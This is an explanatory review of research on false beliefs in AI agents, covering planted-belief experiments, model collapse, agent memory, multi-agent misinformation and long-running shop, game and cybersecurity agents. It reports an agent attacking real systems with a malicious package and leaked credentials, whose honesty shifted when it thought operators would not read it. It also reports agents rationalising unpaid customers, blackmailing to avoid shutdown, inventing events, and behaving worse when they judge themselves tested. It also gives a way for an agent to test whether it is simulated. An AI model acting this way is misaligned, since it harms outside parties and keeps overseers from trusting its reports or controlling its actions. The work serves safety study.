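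Experiments that plant beliefs show that a language model can hold a false belief, but not how often false beliefs arise on their own. Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens of text to plant each belief. A widespread misconception in a model's original training data might have a comparable effect, but an agent that decides halfway through a task that it is in a simulation has had no such training. Its belief exists only in its context, and the beliefs that Slocum and colleagues planted through context were easy to dislodge. However, those beliefs came from instructions, and an agent may defend its own conclusions more firmly. The experiments by Hu and colleagues are closer to the agent's situation, because their models drew the conclusion themselves.

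Most of the planted beliefs also had no use to the model. Believing that cakes bake at 450°F did not make Llama's task easier, whereas an agent that believes it is in a simulation has an excuse to continue a forbidden action. Experiments with neutral facts therefore leave out biased reasoning. Sutradhar and Roger did try to change whether models thought they were being tested, but their special field worked no better than ordinary instructions. They do not claim that the models believed the information in this field about their situation.

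The models in these studies are also much weaker than today's best. In tests on open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, planted beliefs were at least as firm in larger models as in smaller ones. Sutradhar and Roger still expect that more capable models may be harder to fool, because they have more knowledge and are better at detecting conflicts.

Fresh copies of a model trained to hold a false belief share that belief, but researchers in these experiments still have the model from before that training. They therefore know the correct diagnosis in advance, which makes planted beliefs useful for testing detection methods.

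Tests that use planted beliefs may be too easy, however. Slocum and colleagues found that document training can cause a model to bring up the planted subject in unrelated conversations. Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often exposed the planted one, probably because the invented documents used so many words expressing surprise. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow subject also leaves traces in a model's activations. A detector that finds a planted belief may only be detecting these side effects of training, and could miss a false belief that arose without them.

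## Experiments on self-training and groups of models

In the experiments on planted beliefs, researchers supplied both the falsehood and the support for it. A system can also generate support for its own mistakes when its output is fed back to it as input. For example, an agent might write a guess into a file and later read it as fact. In a group of agents, another agent can repeat the guess in a message, which then looks like independent confirmation.

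Suppose an agent gives a claim odds of 1 to 99, and ten other agents then tell it that the claim is true. All ten are repeating one article, which is three times as likely to exist if the claim is true than if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds should rise to 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%. But if the agent treats the ten reports as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and gets about 596 to 1, a probability of 99.8%. The repetitions add no evidence beyond the article itself, because the ten agents would have repeated it whether or not the claim was true.

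The model in the slot-machine example of self-delusion made a similar mistake when it treated its own choice as an expert's. A system needs evidence that does not depend on its earlier output to correct such a loop.

### Training on a model's own output

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each new model learns from text the previous one wrote, the models gradually lose information about the real data, as *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) recounts. Researchers call this model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says errors build up over the generations for three reasons: a finite sample misses some of the data, a model can't represent the data exactly, and training is imperfect.

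The first of these errors is easy to calculate. If a fact appears in 1% of texts, a sample of 100 texts has a 37% chance of missing it (0.99¹⁰⁰). A model trained only on a sample that misses the fact never learns it, and neither does any later model trained only on the first model's output.

Keeping the original data prevents much of the damage. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse no longer occurs if developers add each generation's text to the real data instead of replacing that data. But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that accumulating data only delays collapse, and a mathematical result in which collapse persists even when real and generated data are mixed. Part of the disagreement may arise because researchers define "collapse" differently. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* describes a model that avoids getting steadily worse but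 is still worse than one trained purely on real data. Regularly adding new real data is a stronger remedy, according to research cited in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025).

Developers train models on other models' output. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety document published with the model, lists synthetic data from other models alongside public web pages and other datasets. This is far from the setup that guarantees collapse, which uses no real data. But real data can only correct mistakes about subjects they cover. Text collected in 2024 can't correct a mistake about 2026, and preserving the original text also preserves any misconceptions that were common in it.

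### Agents that rely on their own notes

An agent can also learn from its own output without retraining, by keeping notes between tasks. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) distinguishes between records of what the agent did and whether it succeeded, and the rules it infers from those records. Suppose the hospital agent writes down a rule that certificates dated after 2024 are forgeries. On its next job, it follows this rule and rejects a genuine certificate. If someone deletes the rule, the record of the rejection remains, and the agent may infer the same rule from it again.

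Wang, Panaganti and Zhou ran agents through ten rounds of practice on simulated tasks, such as household chores and online shopping. Some agents wrote rules for the task at hand and then discarded them, while others stored the rules for later use. The agents that discarded their rules did better in all four comparisons, by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points. The largest gap was for Llama-4-Scout on household chores, where the agent succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded its rules and 26.7% when it stored them.

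These results show that stored rules can do harm, but they don't show that agents recreate deleted errors. In most of the six settings, rules associated with failure were more likely to descend from other rules associated with failure, but difficult tasks could explain this correlation. In a more direct test on 30 tasks, an agent succeeded 40% of the time with correct rules, 23% with no rules and 20% with wrong rules. The difference between having no rules and having wrong ones was about one task.

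The agents recorded whether each task had succeeded, which gave them an outside check. This evidently did not stop them from keeping bad rules, perhaps because a failed task doesn't show which rule was at fault. Keeping only raw records doesn't fully solve the problem either. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents imitate the mistakes in their old records, then store the results as examples for later tasks.

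Repairing the memory may also not be enough, because a wrong answer can influence the questions that follow it. In *When Errors Become Memories* (2026), correcting the memory helped more than correcting those questions, but removing nearly all of the error required correcting both. The study also found errors that stayed in memory without showing up in the agent's answers.

Experience can change how an agent behaves as well as how accurate it is. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents in a simulated household after every 20 steps of learning. Attempts to make them do something harmful soon succeeded more often, even though all their memories came from harmless tasks. No model returned to its starting level of safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that the change can be abrupt and can follow from particular incidents. Neither result requires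 false beliefs, but both show that agents don't necessarily correct themselves as they gain experience.

### A false claim in a network of agents

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the machine equivalent of the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory. They invented 540 claims, ranging from plausible (a pop group has a new member) to impossible. In each trial, one agent had instructions to promote a claim, and five "honest" agents had no instructions to favour it.

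The promoter first published an article on a small simulated web, which until then had contained only background pages that did not mention the invented thing. Ten rounds followed. In each round, every agent:

1. searched the web for the claim and read the top three results;
2. read its neighbours' latest messages, then accepted the claim, rejected it or said it was uncertain;
3. updated a private memory that carried over to the next round;
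4. published an article supporting the claim, if it was the promoter or had accepted the claim.

When Yu and colleagues asked the ten models about the claims outside the group experiment, the models accepted between 0 and 9.1% of them. After ten rounds, the honest agents accepted between 33.7% and 96.0%, depending on the model and on which agents could message each other. The rate averaged 35.1% for Claude Sonnet 5, 50.4% for GPT-5.5 and 94.5% for Qwen3-32B. An earlier benchmark, *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026), also found that nearly all the agents it tested were highly vulnerable to collective false memories.

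The belief also affected the agents' advice. When Yu and colleagues later asked for three recommendations in the invented item's category, the item appeared in 13.1 to 75.8% of the answers, depending on the model and on whether it could search again. The paper cites a similar case from outside the laboratory in 2026, when paid services published many web articles about a nonexistent smart wristband and several AI assistants recommended it.

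Repetition mattered less than the example of ten witnesses would suggest. In follow-up tests on a small model, Qwen3-8B, acceptance was 85.0% with web search alone, 27.5% with conversation alone and 6.6% with memory alone. One invented article among ten search results produced 88.1% acceptance, and five or more produced at least 98.0%. When the honest agents never published anything, acceptance was still 83.1%, compared with 84.4% in the full experiment. Most of the effect therefore came from agents trusting the promoter's articles rather than reinforcing one another's belief.

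"Delusion" is the wrong word for most of these cases, because the agents were gullible and misinformed. The 88.1% figure comes from a model that only read the search results, with no earlier discussion or memory. Fresh copies shown the same pages would mostly make the same mistake.

To test whether acceptance of the false claim would persist, Yu and colleagues removed its promoter halfway through. In the two small models they tested, acceptance had changed by at most 0.8 percentage points by the end, at any level of plausibility. This shows that silencing the source of a falsehood is not enough to undo its acceptance. However, the false articles stayed online and nobody offered the agents evidence against the claim, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would resist correction.

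Their trials of remedies are a better test of that. All of them used Qwen3-8B:

| Remedy | Introduced | Final acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.4% |
| Reminder to think independently and judge the evidence | At the start | 79.7% |
| "Official" label on the original background pages | At the start | 83.4% |
| Articles refuting the claim | After round 5 | 57.1% |
| Correction sent to every honest agent | After round 5 | 27.8% |

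The official labels probably failed because the labelled pages contained nothing about the invented thing. The two corrections worked much better, but both require someone who already knows that the claim is false, and the more effective one also requires that person to be able to reach every agent. Even then, agents accepted the claim in more than a quarter of their final answers. The agents that did so come closer to delusion, because they had received a correction that most other agents could use.

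### Long conversations without a task

Two copies of a model talking to each other can drift without anyone introducing a falsehood. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described connecting two copies and telling them, for example, that they had complete freedom. In 90 to 100% of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. By 30 turns, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit phrases, strings of emoji or empty messages standing for silence. One transcript contained the same spiral emoji 2,725 times. Anthropic had not trained the model to do this and called it a "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that conversations tend to reach from different starting points.

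Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* offers a likely explanation, which is that each copy has a slight bias towards such topics and the bias accumulates as the copies reply to each other. If each reply dwelt on the theme 10% more than the last, the theme would be about 17 times as strong after 30 replies. Nothing in an open-ended conversation counteracts this drift. Giving the model a task only partly prevents it. Opus 4 still reached the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests in which it had a specific task or role. When the copies could end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual phase.

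Later models drift differently. Anthropic ran 200 such conversations per model for its report on Claude Mythos Preview. The bliss state appeared in 32% of conversations for Opus 4.1 and in none for models from the 4.5 generation onwards. Opus 4.6 most often ended up exchanging single emoji, and 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended with the models coherently but circularly discussing why they couldn't finish.

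Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, nevertheless found the bliss state in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B. Three other models mostly did not reach it. The findings on the 4.5 generation may differ because the two groups defined the state differently. Anthropic looked for all-capitals affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, whereas Lopez-Sola and colleagues had a model judge whether a conversation had turned meditative or symbolic.

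They also tested whether the conversations changed what the models said about the world, by placing a finished 60-message conversation in a model's context and then giving the model surveys designed for people. Compared with their answers before any conversation, the models agreed more that nature is conscious and that truth is relative, and less that the world works mechanically. This is a mild loss of grounding, because the models had only talked to copies of themselves and had received no new evidence. It is less clear whether the new answers would guide the models' actions. The models refused harmful requests more often afterwards, but a conversation about arithmetic had a similar effect on DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the spiritual content may not be the cause.

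A chatbot and its user can also form a feedback loop. Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes a study of 19 conversations in which a person raised a grandiose, paranoid or imaginary idea and the chatbot affirmed it, sometimes dismissing the evidence against it. The person took this as support and developed the idea further, and the chatbot went along. Some users came to believe they had found a uniquely conscious chatbot, and one died by suicide. The chatbot may have been agreeing to please the user without relying on the idea, but its agreement stayed in the context and shaped later replies. Friends, relatives and therapists can provide the outside check that the conversation lacks, if the user still listens to them. The researchers suggest that developers test models for this behaviour and add filters that flag such conversations, though they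 acknowledge this raises privacy concerns.

### Using another model as the check

A second model is the easiest outside check to add to most of these loops. In one shopping test, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou had GPT-5.5 inspect each rule before an agent stored it, and the agent's success rate rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. However, an agent that discarded its rules succeeded 56.0% of the time, and giving it the approved rules as well reduced this to 44.0%. GPT-5.5 could judge whether a rule looked sensible, but the rules it approved could still make an agent worse at shopping.

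The first model can also influence the second. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, staged 20-turn debates on controversial topics. When a model debated itself, the conversation settled into a style characteristic of that model. When two different models debated, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, which picked up habits such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. The study measured style and opinion, not accuracy, but a reviewer that drifts towards the agent it is reviewing becomes less independent.

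A checker may do better if it is stronger than the model that made the mistake. When a Claude Opus 5 agent promoted the claims to other Opus 5 agents that could all message each other, Yu and colleagues measured 47.2% acceptance. When the much weaker Qwen3-8B promoted them, Opus 5 accepted only 10.0%, although this test used a sample of 100 claims. Developers don't have this advantage when they need to check their most capable model.

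## False beliefs observed in long-running agents

Agents have formed false beliefs while working, without anyone planting them. The best-known early cases date from 2025, when developers began leaving agents to run shops and play games for days at a time. The reports are anecdotes, but they include details that experiments on planted beliefs leave out, such as what the agent was trying to do when it made the error and what, if anything, corrected it.

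### The delivery that had not arrived yet

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the AI safety company Andon Labs, describes a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It orders stock by email and tells a second agent to fill the machine. The main agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, though it can save as many notes as it likes. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, which takes 5 to 10 hours.

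Many of the breakdowns began with the same small mistake. On the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email, the agent assumed the goods had arrived, although they might not come until later that day. It told the second agent to stock the machine, and the second agent replied that there was nothing to stock. The agent could have solved the problem by waiting a few hours.

In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched for a support team that did not exist. It also misread the rules, believing that the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the actual limit was ten days without paying the $2 daily fee. It announced that the business had closed. The simulation kept charging the fee, which was good evidence that the business was still open, but the agent concluded that someone was stealing from it and emailed the FBI's internet crime centre. It repeatedly received an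 automatic message to continue its mission, but it refused and eventually replied that the business could not physically exist. By its own count, it still had $476. The email was part of the simulation, so the only harm was a failed run.

This comes close to a delusion in the working sense, because the agent acted on the belief and treated contrary evidence as support for it. The other Sonnet runs are only a rough substitute for a comparison with fresh copies, because the successful ones never had to interpret the same sequence of messages. Still, three of the five runs made money under the same rules, so the model was able to run the shop.

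Claude 3.5 Haiku kept believing that a supplier had taken $272.50 and sent nothing. The goods had arrived, but Haiku had checked its stock only once, before the delivery. It wrote to the supplier every day, cutting its deadline from 30 days to one second and raising its claim for damages to $54,520.50. The dogmatic agent in the theorem also never tests its belief, but the threat of hell deters it, whereas Haiku could easily have checked its stock again.

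One agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, recovered. It declared its business a failure early on, then spent hundreds of messages doing nothing useful and begging for something to do. Eventually it reread a delivery email that had been in its inbox for some time and noticed that the date was later than its attempt to stock the machine. It tried again and made some sales.

### The shopkeeper in a blue blazer

Andon Labs then helped Anthropic set up a real shop for *Project Vend*. A copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran the small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers over Slack. It also kept notes, because its full history was too long to fit in its context. Andon Labs staff filled the shelves.

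On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius said it had discussed restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional home of the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

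Claudius had plenty of evidence that it was not a person. Its standing instructions called it a digital agent, and Anthropic's staff told it that a language model can't wear clothes. It responded by trying to send a series of alarmed emails to Anthropic's security team. Then it worked out that the date was 1 April. Its notes described a meeting with security that never happened, where it was told that it had been altered to think it was human as an April Fool's joke. After giving staff this explanation, it went back to work.

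A second false belief therefore seems to have ended the first. Anyone watching only Claudius's behaviour would have thought it had fully recovered, but its notes still contained a meeting that never happened. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode or how Claudius got out of it. It points out that the setup was somewhat deceptive, because Claudius had been told it was using email when it was using Slack. This justified some suspicion about its situation, but not the conclusion that it had a body. The harm was small, mainly baffled staff and a quarrel with the people who filled the shelves.

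Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) continued with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, better tools and a second agent as chief executive. The shop largely stopped losing money. Anthropic gives much of the credit to procedures, such as making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The chief executive helped less, partly because it was the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Left alone overnight, the two agents drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence", much as copies of Claude do in open-ended conversations. In this case, the drift also affected what they wrote about the business. One message claimed an infinite pipeline of business across four continents, but the machines were only in San Francisco, New York and London. Firmer instructions eventually stopped these conversations.

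Claudius also accepted an employee's unsupported claim about a vote on what to name the chief executive, and announced that another employee, Mihir, had been elected chief executive. The project's overseers had to take back control. This was gullibility, which is easier to correct than delusion, but an agent that is mistaken about who its boss is will take instructions from the wrong person.

### The right answer to a different game

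An agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro spent many hours of a Pokémon game searching for an item that the game does not contain. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) explains the mistake. In the original games, Red and Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys him a drink from a vending machine, but in the later remakes he wants a special item called TEA. The agent was playing the original but tried several times to find the TEA or give it to the guard.

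This belief came from knowledge in the model's weights that was accurate for a different game. In a second run, the developer told the model to disregard prior knowledge, which partly worked. The agent's memory also caused problems. According to The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue*, the system summarised earlier messages about every 100 actions. These summaries may have omitted the failed searches, and hallucinations also contaminated the agent's context. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), notes that the agent tended to repeat actions from its history once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens.

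The agent did finish the game, so it must have eventually bought the guard a drink. PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon* reports that the first run took over 813 hours and the second took 406.5, compared with about 26 hours for a typical human player. It attributes the delay partly to the TEA and partly to a tendency to panic. The developer made other changes between the runs, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the instruction to disregard prior knowledge.

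### The wrong year, again and again

Gemini denied the date even though the run was short and the task was easy. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that Karpathy tested the model one day before its release on 18 November. The false belief lasted for part of one conversation, did no damage, and ended after a search.

The same error recurred in new conversations, however. The user in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* saw it in April 2025, Karpathy saw it in a newer model seven months later, and it was still appearing in February 2026. One reader of *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* commented that Gemini's reasoning often looked like this. A restart would probably have saved Sonnet's shop, but it can't remove a tendency that is in the weights.

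### Customers who were part of the simulation

Several cases reported in 2026 involve an agent's beliefs about whether its surroundings are real. The Rusty Claw's *Am I in a (cheap) simulation?*, a web page addressed to AI agents, argues that models from several laboratories have used the belief that they are in a simulation to justify harm. Its first example is Claude Mythos 5, which attacked real systems. The other two are Claude Fable 5, which failed to pay a customer, and Gemini, which behaved worse once it decided it was in a simulation. These two examples look weaker in the original sources.

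The Fable 5 example comes from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The Rusty Claw says the model skipped the payment, but Andon Labs quotes only the model's reasoning that it "could reasonably skip" paying because the customers were part of the simulation. The customers were in fact simulated, and no real person was owed anything, so the case isn't a delusion.

Andon Labs treats Fable 5's appeal to being in a simulation as rationalisation, and the model's other behaviour supports this. In one run, it ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a price-fixing deal that could pass as "market stabilization". It would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. A model that really acted on the principle that nothing in a simulation matters would have had no reason to refuse. Andon Labs speculates that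 the model's limits depend on how easily others could detect the misconduct. A later model, Claude Opus 5, seems to have misbehaved without much of an excuse. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it paid customers only $8.54 across six runs of a competitive version of the test, and attributes its misconduct to the pursuit of profit.

The excuse would matter more in a real business. In a talk recorded by AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson described AI agents that run a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm and have interviewed and hired people. He showed the Fable 5 quotation and warned that models behave differently in simulations. An agent in a real café might therefore treat its staff better than Fable 5 treated its customers, if it can tell that the café is real.

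The Gemini example comes from Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware*, which put Gemini 3.1 Pro through three sets of artificial tests. In the first, an agent must complete a clinic's patient records before an audit, although some of the data are missing. In the second, it must guess a secret number from unreliable hints. It is told not to cheat, but it can open a file that contains the answer. In the third, it can blackmail an executive to avoid being wiped. Another model read Gemini's reasoning and recorded whether Gemini thought the scenario was contrived and, if so, what kind of scenario Gemini thought it was.

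Gemini acted unethically less often than its overall rate when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and more often when it thought it was solving a puzzle or taking part in a simulation. These results suggest that the effect of thinking it is being tested depends on the kind of test the model has in mind. This complicates a reader's joking suggestion, in a comment under *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, that keeping the world strange would keep AI well behaved because it would always think it was being tested.

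Gemini was right that the scenarios were artificial but wrong about their purpose, and the study doesn't show that this mistake caused the bad behaviour. Few cases fell into the simulation category, and the researchers disagreed about whether one of their examples belonged there. In another case, Gemini called the scenario a classic ethics test, falsified the data anyway and admired the "incredibly clever puzzle". The direction of the effect also varies between models. According to The Rusty Claw, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail more often when it described a scenario as real.

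The Rusty Claw suggests a way for an agent to check whether it is in a simulation. The agent posts a message, has a hash of it recorded in a new Bitcoin block, and verifies the block with code it has written itself. A new block is harder to fake than a web page or a clock because producing one takes computing work worth about 3 bitcoin. A cheap simulation therefore can't pass the check. An agent could still conclude that it was in an expensive simulation, so the check helps only if the agent thinks that is less likely than being in the real world.

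### What the cases have in common

| Agent | What blocked its task | Mistake about time or identity | How long the belief lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, simulated shop | Goods not yet delivered | Delivery time | Over 800 messages | Nothing |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, simulated shop | Goods not yet delivered | Delivery time | At least 124 days, by its own count | Nothing |
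| Gemini 2.0 Flash, simulated shop | Goods not yet delivered | Delivery time | Over 800 messages | The date on an old email |
| Claudius, real shop | Unclear | Took itself for a person | About a day | An invented explanation |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pokémon | A guard | None, but the wrong version of the game | Many hours | Probably buying a drink |
| Gemini 3, chat | Nothing | The year | Part of one conversation | A search |

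Mistakes about time or identity appear in five of the six cases. A language model has no clock or body, so it has to infer the time and its own identity from text, and a wrong inference can affect how it interprets everything else. Blocked tasks are nearly as common, and they give the agent something to explain. The agents in the simulated shops blamed a disaster or a crime before ruling out a late delivery.

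Long runs gave these beliefs time to cause trouble, but a full memory does not explain how they arose. Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of only 0.167 between the day a model stopped selling and the day its 30,000-token memory filled up. On average, Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory was full, and Haiku stopped 24 days before. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with a larger memory did worse. What an agent wrote may matter more than how much it wrote, since Sonnet's closure notices and Claudius's invented meeting both became part of the text that later steps relied on. Self-written rules harmed agents in the same way in the memory experiments.

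### What case reports cannot show

We can't tell from these cases how often agents become deluded. People published them because they were strange or funny, and they don't publish transcripts of ordinary runs. Even the most systematic source, *Vending-Bench*, has only five runs per model. If one run in five breaks down, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 70%. We don't yet have a rate from real shops either. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven vending machines in offices, but to calculate a rate, someone would have to search all their transcripts for the same failure, using the same criteria. The most dramatic cases also involve models far less capable than today's best.

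It is also unclear whether some of the agents were playing a part. Anthropic describes Claudius as having slipped into roleplaying a human. Sonnet's last messages read like fiction, imitating a crime database and a proclamation by the universe. But a fictional style doesn't rule out a real belief. Gemini 2.0 Flash was narrating its own despair as a story when it noticed the date on the email and acted on it.

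Role-play usually stops when someone ends the scene, but nobody did that in Sonnet's run. The only message it received was an automatic one telling it to continue. To help distinguish role-play from delusion, researchers could resample the run from just before the email to the FBI and ask Sonnet, outside the story, whether the shop was still open and why the fee was still being charged. If Sonnet answered correctly and then reported the theft anyway, it was probably acting. If it still insisted that the business had closed, despite having the stock list and the rules in front of it, delusion would be the better explanation.

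## Claude Mythos 5 and the internet it called simulated

During a security test in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 spent hours attacking real computers that it described in its reasoning as part of an exercise. Anthropic later published a lightly redacted transcript and replayed the run from many points with the evidence changed. Nobody did this for the agents that ran shops or played Pokémon, so this case shows much more clearly what an agent believed and whether the belief affected its actions.

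On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. This prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. On 9 September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

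All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In these exercises, a model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information, the "flag". The instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access and did not list which systems the model was allowed to attack. A configuration mistake had left the model connected to the internet. The safeguards that stop released models from carrying out cyberattacks were off, as is normal in these tests.

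### How the run unfolded

Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions. By about the 30th, it had found credentials inside the exercise that gave it a route to the real internet. It also found a document instructing the fictional company's staff to install a software package from PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. No package of that name existed. Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious one and wait for the company to install it.

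At action 81, Claude Mythos 5 ran into PyPI's bot protection and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". It reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". Then it convinced itself again that the internet was simulated. It didn't recognise the organisations that had issued the websites' security certificates, although they were genuine, and it took the systems' 2026 date as proof that someone had staged the whole environment. Gemini 3 had made the same mistake about the date, but could act on it only by arguing with a user.

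Mythos 5 spent most of the run getting a PyPI account. At one point, it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number that it needed to register an email address. It published the package at around action 1,400, and 15 real systems installed it before PyPI removed it within the hour. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware. One scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the live database of the company that ran it. The model thought the scanners were scripted actors in the exercise. The session timed out while the model was preparing another package.

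### Whether the model could read the evidence

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet, Anthropic showed each tool output from the run to fresh copies of the model, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only three outputs (about 1%) as real. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not said whether the other 27% were real.

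Part of this gap arises because the researchers asked the copies a direct question, whereas the agent was working on its task and had no reason to comment on every output. But even among the outputs it took a position on, it called fewer than 2% real.

A more serious objection is that the copies hadn't read the instructions. The agent had good reason to expect a simulation, because its developer had told it that it was in one. The July report also notes that these exercises often include realistic details, so realism is not clear evidence that a target is real. The comparison shows that Mythos 5 could recognise outputs that look real, but it doesn't show what a copy would have concluded if it had also read the instructions. A fairer test would give the copies the instructions and all the outputs, and leave out only the agent's own reasoning.

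### What it admitted when asked

The answers Mythos 5 gave partway through the run weaken this objection, because it had the instructions and everything else in front of it when it gave them. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The instructions evidently didn't stop it from seeing the possibility.

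The rate was about 60% until action 170, then fell to about 15% by action 250, although signs that the internet was real kept accumulating. After the first compaction, at around action 870, it dropped to almost zero and stayed there while the model published the package. After the second, at around action 1,690, it jumped to about 40% and then settled near 30%. The two compactions may have had opposite effects because of what each summary kept.

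An acknowledgement could be as weak as "10% chance", so the 88% peak doesn't mean that the model mostly believed it was attacking real systems. The model also often answered a general question such as "What's going on?" differently from a pointed one about the internet.

The supposed audience also affected Mythos 5's answers. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers normally and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. It was also slightly less likely to acknowledge harm just after a dangerous action than after a harmless one (13% against 17%). Anthropic says neither effect is large. The private-note result is still a problem for the view that the model was simply mistaken, since a sincere belief about the internet shouldn't depend on who will read the answer.

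When the model admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said that the environment was certainly simulated. In 7%, it stopped or reduced what it was doing. In one exchange, Mythos 5 first put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding, it called this figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%, although it had learned nothing new about the target. It also promised to stop if it encountered identity checks that looked genuine. In the actual run, when it was required to provide a phone number, it looked for one instead of stopping.

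### What happened when researchers changed the evidence

Anthropic used resampling to test whether the belief in a simulation was driving the attack, which answers to questions can't show. The researchers returned to two early points: action 58, when Mythos 5 was still exploring, and action 67, when it was about to commit to its plan. They edited the latest output or added a new one so that the internet looked more clearly real or more clearly simulated, for example by changing certificate details. Then they let the model continue for five turns.

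At action 67, adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real, from about 11% to 88%. Its behaviour hardly changed, and it took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays whether the added evidence pointed to a real internet, a simulated one or neither. At action 58, it did so in between 74% and 89% of replays in all three conditions. In one replay, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real PyPI or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

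A blunter edit, a line at the top of the output stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica, did stop Mythos 5 from continuing with its original way of publishing the package. It never did so in these replays, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated place to publish the package. Whether the target was real seems to have affected the model's behavior, but only when the output left no room for doubt.

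In another experiment, the researchers inserted a user message near the harmful actions, saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The message did not address whether the environment was real. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the message came right before its decision. The rate fell to 55% with one turn of the model's own activity in between, 45% with two turns, and 40% with three. Without the message, it never stopped.

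Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects that it also contributed to the biased reading of evidence. Three turns is a tiny part of a run of nearly 2,000. The experiment doesn't show why the reminder's effect faded. The model may have taken its own recent actions as evidence that they were allowed, much as the guessing model in the slot-machine example treated its own choice as an expert's. Or it may just give more weight to the most recent text.

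These replays all start from a transcript in which Mythos 5 was already pursuing its plan, and in the longer ones another Claude model wrote the tool outputs. They are therefore better for comparing the effects of different edits than for estimating how often Mythos 5 would attack in a new task.

### The other three incidents

The other models in Anthropic's reports also reached real systems, but they explained those systems differently:

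| Model | Why it looked beyond its target | How it explained the real systems | What ended the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | A document pointed it to PyPI | A simulated internet | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | A replica of the internet, then other competitors' targets | It recognised a real company |
| Opus 4.7 | It could not find the flag | A real company taking part in the exercise | It lost access |
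| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It had cut off its own target and could not quit | Machines built for the exercise | It used up its token budget |

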